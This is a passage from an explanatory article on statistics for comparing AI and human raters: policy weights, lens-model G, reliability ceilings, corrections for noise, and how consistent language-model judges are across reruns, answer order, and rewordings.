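Those numbers of cases and cues come from James Roose and Doherty's study of insurance managers. Doherty and colleagues report that the company supplied 360 files and that the researchers set aside 160 to check the policies. The managers' R values come from this check, so even the policy with the lowest value, 0.45, captured a real pattern in that manager's judgments. Hammond ran a similar check in an early study of clinicians estimating IQ. He fitted each clinician's policy on 39 patients and used it to predict that clinician's estimates for another 39, and the median correlation was 0.85. Even a flawless description of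 a policy can't predict noisy judgments perfectly. If a rater's reliability is 0.78, the highest correlation such a description could reach with the rater's single ratings is about 0.88, the square root of 0.78.

When Roose and Doherty averaged the managers' judgments, R rose to 0.74, higher than for any individual manager. Averaging cancels noise, but it also cancels habits that only one or two managers have, so the increase doesn't show how much of each manager's residual was noise.

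### Comparing two sets of weights

It is most informative to compare raters' weights one cue at a time. In the steady pair, one more point of intent raises the person's rating by 0.2 and the model's by 0.8, so the developer can see exactly what they disagree about. Raw weights are better for this than standardised ones, because noise spreads out a rater's judgments and so shrinks the standardised weights. If detail and intent are uncorrelated and vary equally, the steady person's standardised weights are 0.97 for detail and 0.24 for intent. The careless person follows the same formula, but noise reduces these weights to 0.69 and 0.17. The raw weights should come out at about 0.8 and 0.2 for both people, whereas a developer who compared the standardised weights could easily conclude that the careless person cares less about everything.

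*Relative weights* avoid this by expressing each weight as a share of the rater's total, which gives 80% and 20% for both people. But they leave out the overall size of the weights, so a model that compresses all its scores into half the scale would have the same relative weights too.

Some researchers summarise the whole comparison in one number, the *cosine similarity*. They treat each set of weights as an arrow in a space with one dimension per cue, and take the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Weller and Barkett used it to compare language models with a court and with a bank.

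The cosine depends on the units of the cues. For the steady pair it is 0.47, but if the researcher scored intent from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 10, each rater's raw weight for intent would be a tenth as large and the cosine would rise to 0.94, although neither rater's policy had changed. Standardising the cues first, as Weller and Barkett did, prevents this, but the weights then depend on how widely each cue varies in the sample.

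G can also be calculated directly from the weights:

G = β₁′Σβ₂ / √(β₁′Σβ₁ · β₂′Σβ₂)

β₁ and β₂ are the two raters' weights, written as columns, and the prime turns a column into a row so that the multiplication gives a single number. Σ is the covariance matrix of the cues, a table of their variances and of the covariance between each pair. The top of the fraction is the covariance between the two sets of predicted ratings, and the bottom is the product of their standard deviations. This is therefore the same G as in the lens model equation. It doesn't change with the units, because Σ changes to match. If the cues are uncorrelated and vary equally, G equals the cosine.

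G and the cosine can differ greatly when cues are correlated. Suppose one rater uses only detail, with weights (1, 0), and another uses only intent, with weights (0, 1). If both cues have a variance of 1 and they correlate at 0.8, the numerator of G is 0.8 and its denominator is 1, so G is 0.8 while the cosine is 0.

| | Cosine | G, uncorrelated cues | G, cues correlated at 0.5 | G, cues correlated at 0.8 |
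|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail only and intent only | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Steady pair | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The cosine is the better guide to whether a model has the same priorities as a panel, while G is the better guide to how often they will disagree in practice. Researchers can estimate the weights on uncorrelated cases, then calculate G using the Σ of the cases the model will be used on.

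### How noise can look like different values

Overfitting lowers the cosine as well as G, because noise pushes two raters' estimated weights away from the true ones in unrelated directions. When both rate the same cases and their noise is independent, the effect on G is roughly

measured G ≈ true G × √(λ₁λ₂), where λ = R² / (R² + (1 − R²) × k / (m − 1))

λ is the share of the variance in a rater's predicted ratings that comes from the true policy, and R is that rater's true linear consistency.

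Suppose a model and two people share exactly the same policy on 10 cues, and all three rate the same 50 cases. The model and the more careful person each have an R² of 0.9. The other person is erratic, with an R of 0.45, like the least consistent of the insurance managers. The model's measured G will be about 0.98 with the careful person and 0.73 with the erratic one. This gap comes entirely from noise, but it could easily be mistaken for a difference in values. With 500 cases, the model's G with the erratic person would rise to 0.96.

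This may have affected much of the published research. When Kaufmann and colleagues corrected their meta-analysis for unreliable measurement and other weaknesses in study design, average G rose from 0.63 to 0.77, and in medicine from 0.61 to 0.82. These figures compare judges with the facts, but errors in the judges' weights lower G in the same way when judges are compared with another rater. The corrections are uncertain because the researchers had to assume a reliability for many of the studies. For one small group of students, the corrected consistency was above 1, the highest possible value.

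A researcher can test whether two raters have the same policy, without assuming how reliable each one is, by dividing the cases at random into two halves. The researcher fits each rater's policy separately in each half and measures how similar that rater's two sets of weights are. With 100 cases, the similarity would be only about 0.49 for the erratic person and about 0.97 for the model. The person's weights from one half and the model's from the other would have a similarity of about 0.69. Dividing this by √(0.49 × 0.97) gives 1.0, which correctly indicates that the policies are the same. If the result were 0.5, noise alone would be unlikely to explain the difference between the raters.

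The person's and the model's weights should be estimated from different halves of the cases because both raters may react to the same unrecorded cue. If the same cases were used for both, that shared reaction would shift both sets of estimates in the same direction and make the policies look more alike than they are. The split should be repeated many times because any single split may give an unusually high or low similarity by chance. When a rater's similarity to itself is close to zero, the correction is too unstable to use, and the only remedy is to collect more judgments.

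*Bootstrap intervals* show how much the results depend on which cases happened to be in the study. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the original cases, with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. It refits both policies to the new sample, then repeats the whole process at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the study repeated some cases, the computer should draw all the ratings of a repeated case together.

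A bootstrap interval for G or the cosine will nearly always lie below 1, even when the raters' true policies are identical, because noise almost always keeps the estimated policies from matching perfectly and resampling doesn't remove its effect. Intervals for the difference between the raters' raw weights on each cue don't have this problem. If the interval for intent runs from 0.4 to 0.8, the model almost certainly gives intent more weight than the person does, but if it runs from −0.3 to 0.9, we can't tell which of them gives it more weight.

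Researchers can also estimate all raters' weights in a single statistical model that allows for measurement error, as *Analyzing Policy Capturing Data Using Structural Equation Modeling for Within-Subject Experiments (SEMWISE)* proposes.

### Do fitted weights describe a real policy?

Fitted weights predict new judgments, and some raters also seem able to recognise their own. Seven of 11 accounting students did so in an initial study, as did 35 of 77 students in a follow-up that Reilly and Doherty published in 1992.

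Beckstead questions how much these results show. The researchers had replaced every weight that wasn't significant with a zero, and most of the students said they had looked for the zeros. The threshold for a zero also varied from student to student. In the first study, an attribute had to explain 0.8% of the variance to count as significant for a student with an R² of 0.90, but 3.9% for a student with an R² of 0.50. This weakens the claim that people know their own policies in detail. Still, the zeros came from each student's own ratings, so they could hardly have helped students find their policies unless the regressions had correctly identified some of the attributes the students disregarded.

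The salary study at Bowling Green State University provides stronger evidence. Roose and Doherty asked 42 faculty members to assign ranks and salaries to profiles of their colleagues, based on 28 variables. Forty of them also stated how much weight they gave each variable. Doherty and colleagues report that for all 40, the fitted weights predicted the salaries they assigned to held-out profiles better than their stated weights did. If the two kinds of weights were equally good, the chance of this would be about one in a trillion, the same as 40 coin tosses all landing heads.

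None of this shows that people multiply and add in their heads. According to Scholten and colleagues, Gerd Gigerenzer and Elke Kurz doubted that people weigh every cue when simpler strategies can be about as accurate. For example, someone might choose between two options using only the most informative cue, and look at a second cue only if the first doesn't separate them. The evidence is mixed. In experiments by Arndt Bröder, most participants behaved that way only under tight constraints, such as having to pay for each piece of information. In the other conditions, most of them weighed the cues and added them up. In 1964 Hammond and his colleagues wrote that clinicians' reasoning was nearly identical to multiple regression, but in 1996 he admitted to having overemphasised it.

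The usual reply is that a fitted policy only has to describe how judgments change with the cues. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, the plan for a study of doctors' treatment decisions, states that a linear model may not show what a doctor was thinking but will predict the doctor's judgments and indicate which cues affected them. Fitted policies are therefore enough to show that a human rater and an AI rater respond differently to intent, without explaining how either one reasons.

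Two raters with a G of 1 can still have different policies. Suppose one rater scores each reply at the average of detail and intent, and another scores it at the higher of the two. If the cues are independent and spread evenly over the scale, a regression will give both raters a weight of 0.5 on each cue, and their G will be 1. But a reply with 10 for detail and 0 for intent gets a 5 from the first rater and a 10 from the second. The second rater's R would be 0.87, which could be mistaken for ordinary inconsistency if no cases were repeated. That rater's largest residuals would be on replies that score high on one cue and low on the other.

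## How consistent are people, and how far does that limit agreement?

A person's own consistency limits how closely a model can match their ratings. If someone would give a reply a 3 today and a 7 next week, no model could predict both ratings from the reply alone. A researcher needs to know how often people would rate the same reply differently a second time before concluding that a model's values differ from theirs.

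### Repeated decisions about who gets a kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people online to choose which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and offered each person ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients per session. Many dropped out, so the results cover the 19 and 52 people, respectively, who answered at least half of the questions.

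The patients in the first study differed in life expectancy gained, number of children, past drinking and past crimes. Those in the second differed in years of life gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, ability to work afterwards and obesity. Most pairs were random combinations, but six appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice per session in the second. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered the cues to make these six pairs harder to recognise.

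Three of the six pairs were designed to be easy and three to divide people. In one easy pair, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and the second 10, and the first was also less obese, better able to work and had a dependant. Nearly everyone chose the first. In one pair designed to divide people, an underweight patient with a dependant would gain 10 years, while an obese patient without dependants would gain 20 and be able to work longer hours. The choices split 53% to 47%.

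A person's *stability* on a pair is the share of their answers that went to the patient they chose more often. In the second study, average stability was at least 99% on each uncontroversial pair and between 86% and 88% on the controversial ones. In the first study, it was 90% on the only pair that really divided people. Boerstler and colleagues report that people changed their answers to controversial pairs around 10–18% of the time overall, although the averages for individual pairs run from 10% to 14%. People varied a great deal. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six pairs, while some split almost evenly on a controversial one.

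These figures slightly overstate how consistent people are. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would have a stability of about 59% on average, because one side usually comes up more often than the other. Given the average and the spread for the evenly divided pair, two answers from the same person would differ about 19% of the time, so a stability of 86% doesn't mean that any two answers match 86% of the time.

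Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to alter it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, an average of 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on the evenly divided pair. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the changes either, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five cues, like the controversial ones.

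The difficulty of the decision explained more of the inconsistency. The researchers estimated each participant's weights and used them to score both patients in each pair. On controversial pairs, participants' choices were more stable when the two scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). Noise would produce this pattern, because a small random error can reverse a close decision but not a clear one. Indifference could also produce it, if some people had no preference between the two patients and picked either.

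The highest possible agreement therefore depends on the cases. A model that always gave each person's usual answer would match about 99% of the answers to the easy pairs but only 87% of the answers to the controversial ones. If the model also reversed 5% of its own answers at random, it would match about 83% on the controversial pairs. A developer who saw 83% agreement on those pairs would have no reason to suspect different values.

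### Sacrificial dilemmas

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (*How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, 2022) had 288 people read six stories in which someone could cause one death to save five others, and rate from 1 to 7 whether that person should do it. The same people rated the stories again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed. Because they answered on a scale, the results give a test-retest correlation.

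Test-retest reliability averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.55 to 0.74. About half of the ratings changed by at least a point. Depending on the dilemma, between 8% and 20% of people crossed the midpoint, reversing their view on whether the person should act. In a third round a week later, reliability rose to 0.74, but 12% of the ratings still crossed the midpoint.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's reliability result falls in the middle of the range they cite for other measures of moral judgment, 0.44 to 0.82. This suggests that dilemmas like theirs are not unusually hard to judge consistently, even though they deliberately set one moral concern against another. The instability was also spread across many participants. Between the first two rounds, just over half reversed at least one judgment, and most of those reversed only one or two.

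### Noise or a change of policy?

A changed answer may be noise, or the person may have changed their mind. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong reasoned that people who had changed their minds for a reason would mostly stick to the new view. Instead, people who changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing it again. Only about 17% of the changed ratings came from people who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing the stories. People's accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable, but both results suggest that most of the changes were noise.

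The kidney studies give a less clear answer. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's choices in each session. Models from two of the same person's sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients. Some disagreement is inevitable with only 60 choices per session, so the researchers repeated the procedure with simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly, and those models agreed on about 88% of pairs.

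The gap could come from random errors, changes of policy, or both. Boerstler and colleagues took it as evidence that people change their policies between sessions, but the simulated participants made no random errors. A real person with a fixed policy who occasionally reversed a choice would also produce somewhat different models from session to session.

The time between sessions helps separate noise from drift. If a person's policy is fixed but noisy, sessions ten days apart should differ no more than sessions a day apart, whereas if the policy drifts, they should differ more. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Agreement between the models for different sessions fell as the gap grew, but the correlation was only −0.12, so drift was slight on average.

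The average combines different kinds of people. Compared with the other participants, 55 often changed their answers to repeated pairs while the models fitted to their sessions stayed similar, which looks like noise around a fixed policy. Another 153 were unstable on both measures, and their weights shifted considerably. The remaining 196, whose answers were more stable, tended to rely on fewer cues as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have been getting tired or working out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness and keep those that came from working out what mattered, but can't tell them apart from the choices alone.

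Interviews can help reveal inconsistency. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), also about kidney allocation, four participants changed their minds about whether a factor was relevant while explaining their reasoning. For two of them, the factor was a patient's dependants.

### Correcting for noise

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed how to estimate what a correlation would be without noise. Noise in one rater's judgments increases their variance. If it is unrelated to the other rater's judgments, it leaves the covariance between the two sets unchanged on average, so the correlation falls:

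observed r = true r × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

The true r is the correlation between the judgments that the two raters would give if each judged every case many times and took the average. Rearranging the equation gives the *correction for attenuation*:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

The square root is the *agreement ceiling*, the correlation that two raters would show if their stable judgments matched perfectly. The careless raters each have a reliability of 0.5, so their ceiling is 0.5. Their observed correlation is also 0.5, so the corrected value is 1. The steady pair have no noise to correct for, so their correlation stays at 0.47. The corrected correlation doesn't require a list of cues, unlike policy similarity (G), and it includes stable habits that a linear policy would miss.

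Suppose a model's ratings correlate with a person's at 0.60, and the model's reliability is 0.95. How we should interpret the 0.60 depends on how reliable the person's ratings are.

| | Human reliability 0.64 | Human reliability 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed correlation | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Agreement ceiling | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Corrected correlation | 0.77 | 0.97 |

With a human reliability of 0.64, noise explains only part of the disagreement. The two raters' stable judgments correlate at 0.77, so about 40% of the variance in one is unrelated to the other. The model and the person may have different values or different beliefs about consequences, or the model may regularly misread some of the replies.

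With a human reliability of 0.40, the observed correlation is almost at the ceiling, so it is no evidence that the model's values differ from the person's. Changing the model's weights could hardly improve the score. Correlated cues in the test set could still hide a difference in weights, and the model could also rate much more severely than the person.

### Why the correction can overshoot

The corrected value is only as accurate as the reliability estimates. Suppose the reliability of 0.64 came from 50 repeated replies. The 95% interval for the true reliability would run from about 0.44 to 0.78, so the corrected correlation could be from 0.70 to 0.93. For a reliability of 0.40 from the same number of replies, it could be from 0.79 to an impossible 1.66. Including the uncertainty in the observed correlation would widen these ranges. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences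 with inhibition tasks*, based on psychological tests of self-control, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72.

More data won't help if the raters changed their standards between sessions. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and two of them later scored 250 of the texts again. Their new scores correlated with their own earlier ones at only 0.579 and 0.419, but with each other's new scores at 0.678. If both had fixed standards and independent noise, the expected correlation between them would be at most about 0.49. Correcting 0.678 for their inconsistency would give 1.38, but a correlation can't exceed 1. The two may have moved towards a similar reading of the task, in which case the low correlations with their earlier scores partly reflect a change in standards.

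The formula also assumes that the raters' errors are independent, and *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that correlated errors call for different corrections. For example, if people see the model's rating before giving their own, an accidentally high rating from the model may pull theirs up. This shared error raises the observed correlation, and Spearman's formula then inflates it further. A corrected value well above 1 is a sign that an estimate or an assumption is wrong.

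### Agreement with oneself and agreement with others

Researchers use "reliability" for two things. *Within-person reliability* is how closely people agree with their own earlier judgments, as in the studies of kidneys and dilemmas. *Between-person reliability* is how closely different people agree with each other. Between-person reliability is more common because it needs only one round of ratings, but it counts any stable difference in people's values as noise.

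In the earlier panel, half the members judge harm by detail alone and half by intent alone. If everyone is perfectly consistent, within-person reliability is 1. If the two cues are also uncorrelated and vary equally, two people chosen at random will agree perfectly if they are from the same half, and their ratings will be uncorrelated if they aren't, so between-person reliability is about 0.5.

A perfectly consistent model that weights detail and intent equally correlates at 0.71 with every person on this panel. Correcting for between-person reliability gives 0.71/√0.5, or 1, because the model matches the panel's average judgment exactly. Correcting for within-person reliability leaves the figure at 0.71, because the model consistently disagrees with each individual. Both results are correct. The first would suit a developer who wants to reproduce the panel's average view, but it isn't evidence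 that the model shares any panelist's values.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) builds this distinction into a statistical framework for human labels. It separates what each annotator believes the right label to be from how reliably they express that belief. Estimating the two separately generally requires the same people to label some items more than once.

### Averaging over a panel

Studies often compare a model with the average rating of a panel, which is more reliable than one person's rating. The *Spearman–Brown formula* gives the reliability of an average of k ratings:

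reliability of the average = k × ρ / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the reliability of a single rating. Averaging k ratings keeps the part they share and divides the variance of the independent part by k. The formula applies both to one person's repeated ratings, where ρ is within-person reliability, and to a panel's ratings, where ρ is between-person reliability. If ρ is 0.40 and the model's reliability is 0.95, the agreement ceiling rises from 0.62 with one rating to 0.85 with five and 0.91 with ten.

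A panel's average can be reliable even when its members disagree. With 20 members, the divided panel's average would have a reliability of about 0.95, even though half the members would still ignore intent and the other half would ignore detail.

Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied these formulas in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* to a system that estimates from photographs how safe a street feels. They collected 3,669 ratings of 494 images and randomly divided each image's raters into two halves, whose averages correlated at 0.356. The Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 gives a reliability of 0.525 for the full average, and its square root gives a ceiling of about 0.72, slightly below the 0.737 reported in the paper. The system's estimates correlated with the average ratings at 0.262, or about 0.36 after dividing by this ceiling, so noise in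 the human ratings falls far short of fully explaining the system's disagreement with people.

Parkinson and colleagues put the reliability of a single rating at 0.138. Using that figure to correct a correlation with the panel's average would wrongly give about 0.71 instead of 0.36. The figure also doesn't show that individuals are inconsistent, because no participant rated the same image twice. Someone who always feels unsafe on a street that others like would lower it just as much as someone who answered at random.

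Treating people's differences as noise is easier to justify when the question is about a shared culture. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) asked 304 people how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had a given physical attribute. It compared 16 language models with two human baselines: how well a typical person's ratings correlate with the average of everyone else's, and the ceiling for agreement with the panel's average. For women and non-binary people, the models' correlations were generally around or above the typical person's. A model can match a typical person without reaching the ceiling, because one person's ratings contain noise and personal differences that a model can avoid.

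### Fourteen annotation studies

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared model–human agreement with agreement between people on a larger scale. The three researchers took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text contained negative campaigning, and drew 100 texts for each question. They and 13 language models labelled every text using the same written rules. The researchers didn't discuss the texts, so they had no information that the models lacked.

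The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Agreement among the three researchers ranged from 0.87 on negative campaigning to −0.02 on emotive rhetoric. In the seven studies where they agreed more, their alpha averaged 0.61, and the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, excluding the oldest model, Mistral 7B. In the other seven studies, the researchers' alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

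People and models also had trouble with the same texts. In the studies with higher agreement, the models matched one researcher's label 89% of the time on average when the other two agreed with each other, but only 66% when those two disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts or rules, and that a mismatch with a human label shouldn't automatically count as a model error.

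The researchers tested this by rewriting the rules for one study, adding clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the researchers rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models agreed with them at between 0.54 and 0.64. Writing the new rules may have brought the researchers' views closer together, but the models had only the text to go on. Two of the smaller models did worse with the longer instructions.

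Low agreement among people can therefore come from faulty instructions. The study can't show how much of the remaining disagreement is noise, because it measured whether coders agreed with each other, not whether each coder was consistent. If the rules are vague, one coder may apply a strict reading throughout, while another's reading may change from text to text. In four of the studies, coders gave the same label more than 85% of the time, so the low alphas also partly reflect how rarely the answer was yes.

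### Why equal agreement does not show equal weights

If several people have the same policy but apply it inconsistently, a consistent model with that policy should agree with each of them better than they agree with each other. A consistent model that only matches their agreement with each other may therefore not share their values. For example, suppose the people have a within-person reliability of 0.5. Any two of them will correlate at 0.5, which becomes 1 after correcting for unreliability. If a perfectly consistent model also correlates at 0.5 with each of them, the corrected value is only 0.71, because the model has no noise of its own to explain the disagreement.

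Two models can also agree equally well with people for different reasons. If both correlate with a panel's average at a, the correlation between the two models can be as low as 2a² − 1, which is 0.62 when a is 0.9 and about zero when a is 0.71. For example, one model might rate by detail alone and another by intent alone. If detail and intent are uncorrelated and the panel's average weights them equally, each model will correlate with that average at 0.71, but the two models' ratings will be uncorrelated.

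Something like this happened in the street-safety study, where Parkinson and colleagues also tried a second system that had done much better on their benchmark. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.250, almost the same as the first system's 0.262, but the two systems correlated with each other at only 0.155.

In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained six image-recognition networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated pictures. The average ratings of 25 people had a reliability of 0.67, and the networks' own reliabilities ranged from 0.81 to 0.91. Given these figures, the highest correlations to expect between the networks' predictions and the ratings were 0.74 to 0.78. The two networks that matched people best reached 0.62 and 0.63. To look for the cues behind similar scores, the researchers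 mapped which parts of each picture had influenced each network's prediction. The maps generally agreed only weakly from one type of network to another, but such maps are imperfect guides to what a network uses, so they may exaggerate the differences.

Two of the six networks had mainly learned to predict image quality. They could still predict authenticity ratings fairly well because people's ratings of quality and authenticity correlated at 0.84.

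## How consistent are language models when they judge the same case again?

The agreement ceiling depends on the model's reliability as well as the person's. Developers can measure a model's reliability by rerunning it thousands of times, but the result depends on what they change between runs. Some models almost always give the same verdict on identical text, yet often reverse it when someone swaps the order of the two answers they are comparing.

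### What a retest means for a model

A language model normally keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so if a developer has it rate the same reply in two separate conversations, the second rating can't be affected by memory of the first, or by fatigue or further thought in between.

Comparing a model's consistency on identical reruns with people's test-retest reliability favors the model, because the human retests are harder. In the studies of kidney allocation and sacrificial dilemmas, people answered on later occasions and saw slightly altered versions of the cases.

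At least six things can change a model's verdict on a case: random sampling, small computational differences, the order of the options, the wording of the instructions, the surrounding text, and a new version of the model. Rerunning the same prompt on the same version tests only the first two.

### Random sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a score z for every possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called the *temperature*, T, controls how much the draw favours high scores:

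probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model has a 60% chance of calling a reply harmful and a 40% chance of calling it harmless. At 0.5, the chance of "harmful" rises to 69%. At zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the answer is always "harmful". The model's scores are the same at all three settings, so a lower temperature hides how close the decision was.

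In Yagubyan's experiment, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the share of verdicts that went against the judge's majority verdict from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini (2024) and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini (2025). Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to computational differences, but the protocol also shuffled the order of the two answers, which could explain many of these changes. One question still had a 50% flip rate at temperature 0, about the rate expected from a judge that always chose the answer shown first.

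Models judge most cases more consistently than these averages suggest. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how readily models give in to users, asked each model each question 33 times, with the options in reverse order in 12 of the runs. All 33 answers were the same for 82.7% of model-question pairs.

Numerical scores vary too. When Yagubyan's two judges scored single answers out of 10, a score typically differed by about 0.6 points from the judge's average for that answer. The scores' reliability was 0.58 for the older model and 0.77 for the newer one. These figures are low partly because nearly all the answers were good, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4, so they differed little in quality. If the answers' true scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would give a reliability of about 0.92.

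A model's average error can stay the same even when its marks for individual answers change. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked physics answers at temperatures of 0.4 and 0.8, and its average error stayed close to its error at temperature 0. But this doesn't show that each answer got the same mark at every temperature.

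Temperature zero can also bias the results, because it rounds every probability to 0 or 1. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites an example from Miller in which this raises the expected share of "true" answers from two thirds to three quarters.

### Computational differences at temperature zero

At temperature zero, a model should always give the same answer to the same text, but sometimes it doesn't because computers round numbers. Rounding means that adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6.

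Rounding makes results differ between runs only if the order of the additions also changes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a chip repeating the same multiplication gets exactly the same result every time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the order changes because providers process many users' requests together, in batches of varying size. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference in the results can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

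According to *GYROval*, Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. With software that made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 were identical. Different texts can still contain the same verdict, so verdicts vary less than the texts do. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, notes that the remaining variation affects only the few items where the model gives two options nearly equal probability.

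Near-perfect repeatability is weak evidence that a model would give the same answer if the instructions were worded differently. Suppose a model has a 51% chance of answering "harmful" with one wording and a 49% chance with an equivalent wording. At temperature zero, it will always answer "harmful" to the first and "harmless" to the second, so a developer who tests only one wording will find perfect consistency. At temperature 1, the developer would see the answers split almost evenly with either wording.

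*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports on a model judge that was repeatable but sensitive to wording. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. When the researchers reran the judge at temperature zero, its main verdicts agreed with the originals at 0.95 and 0.91. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning lowered agreement to 0.68. Replacing the names of the verdicts with neutral codes, while keeping the same definitions, lowered it to 0.57, and the judge left one of the codes unused. It had apparently been relying partly on what the names suggested.

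### The order of the options

In *Reliability without Validity*, the largest of these studies of answer order, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models at temperature zero, with step-by-step reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum where possible. For 17 of the models, they also repeated the same comparisons three to five times and swapped the order of the answers. The table shows results for six of these models on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers.

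| Judge | Released | Test-retest reliability | Inconsistent across reruns | Reversed when order swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 0.992 | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 0.988 | 0.6% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.977 | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.958 | 2.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.932 | 3.5% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 0.889 | 5.7% | 13.7% |

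Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 judges, but swapping the order of the answers reversed nearly a fifth of its verdicts. On JudgeBench, a harder set of answers with objectively correct verdicts, the swap reversed 37% of its verdicts, even though its test-retest reliability was still 0.979. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed about 2% on JudgeBench, but GPT-5.4, also a recent model, reversed over 10% on both sets.

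Some verdicts would have changed even if the order had stayed the same. Subtracting the share that changed on a rerun from the reversal rate leaves about 8% of verdicts changed by order for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. The smaller model's higher reversal rate is therefore probably due to more noise rather than greater sensitivity to order.

Norman and colleagues also report a position bias for each judge, which they define as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the answer in one position. They count anything above 0.10 as severe, and Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192. By that definition, at least 38% of its verdicts should have reversed, unless many were ties. Only 19% did, so the reversal rate is easier to interpret.

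Whether a model favours the first or last option depends on the model and the question format, so a developer can't fix the problem by assuming that models always favour the first. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 moral dilemmas in 1.35 million separate requests. In yes/no questions, the Gemini models leaned towards the option printed first, and the Claude models with a sizeable lean favoured the last. With other labels for the options, the same model could lean the other way. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found a similar reversal in GPT-5-mini, which leaned towards the first option by 15.8 percentage points in one question format and towards the last by 23.3 in another.

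Presenting each case in both orders works better, because the effect of order then cancels. Let p₁ be the chance that the model chooses answer X when X comes first, and p₂ the chance when X comes second. In Huang's method,

preference for X = p₁ + p₂ − 1, and pull of the first position = p₁ − p₂

If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.5, the model has a preference of 0.4 for X and an equally strong pull towards the first position. If p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0, the verdict depends entirely on position and doesn't show which answer the model favours. The method can also separate the effects of other features, such as the word "yes", which can make a model give contradictory answers to two forms of the same question.

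### Equivalent rewordings

The effect of wording is harder to test, because two versions of an instruction may differ slightly in meaning. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) handles this more carefully than most studies. Its judges read a safety policy and a record of what an AI agent had done, then ruled the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe. The researchers rewrote the policy by changing its sentence structure, using synonyms or moving its exceptions to the front. They kept a rewrite only if all three annotators agreed that it preserved six aspects of meaning, including scope, exceptions and how much risk counts as a violation.

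They also reran the original prompt at temperature zero and subtracted the rate at which verdicts still changed. To check that the judges were responding to the policy, they replaced a strict version with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts.

| Judge | Changed on a rerun | Extra changes after equivalent rewording | Changed from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |
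| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
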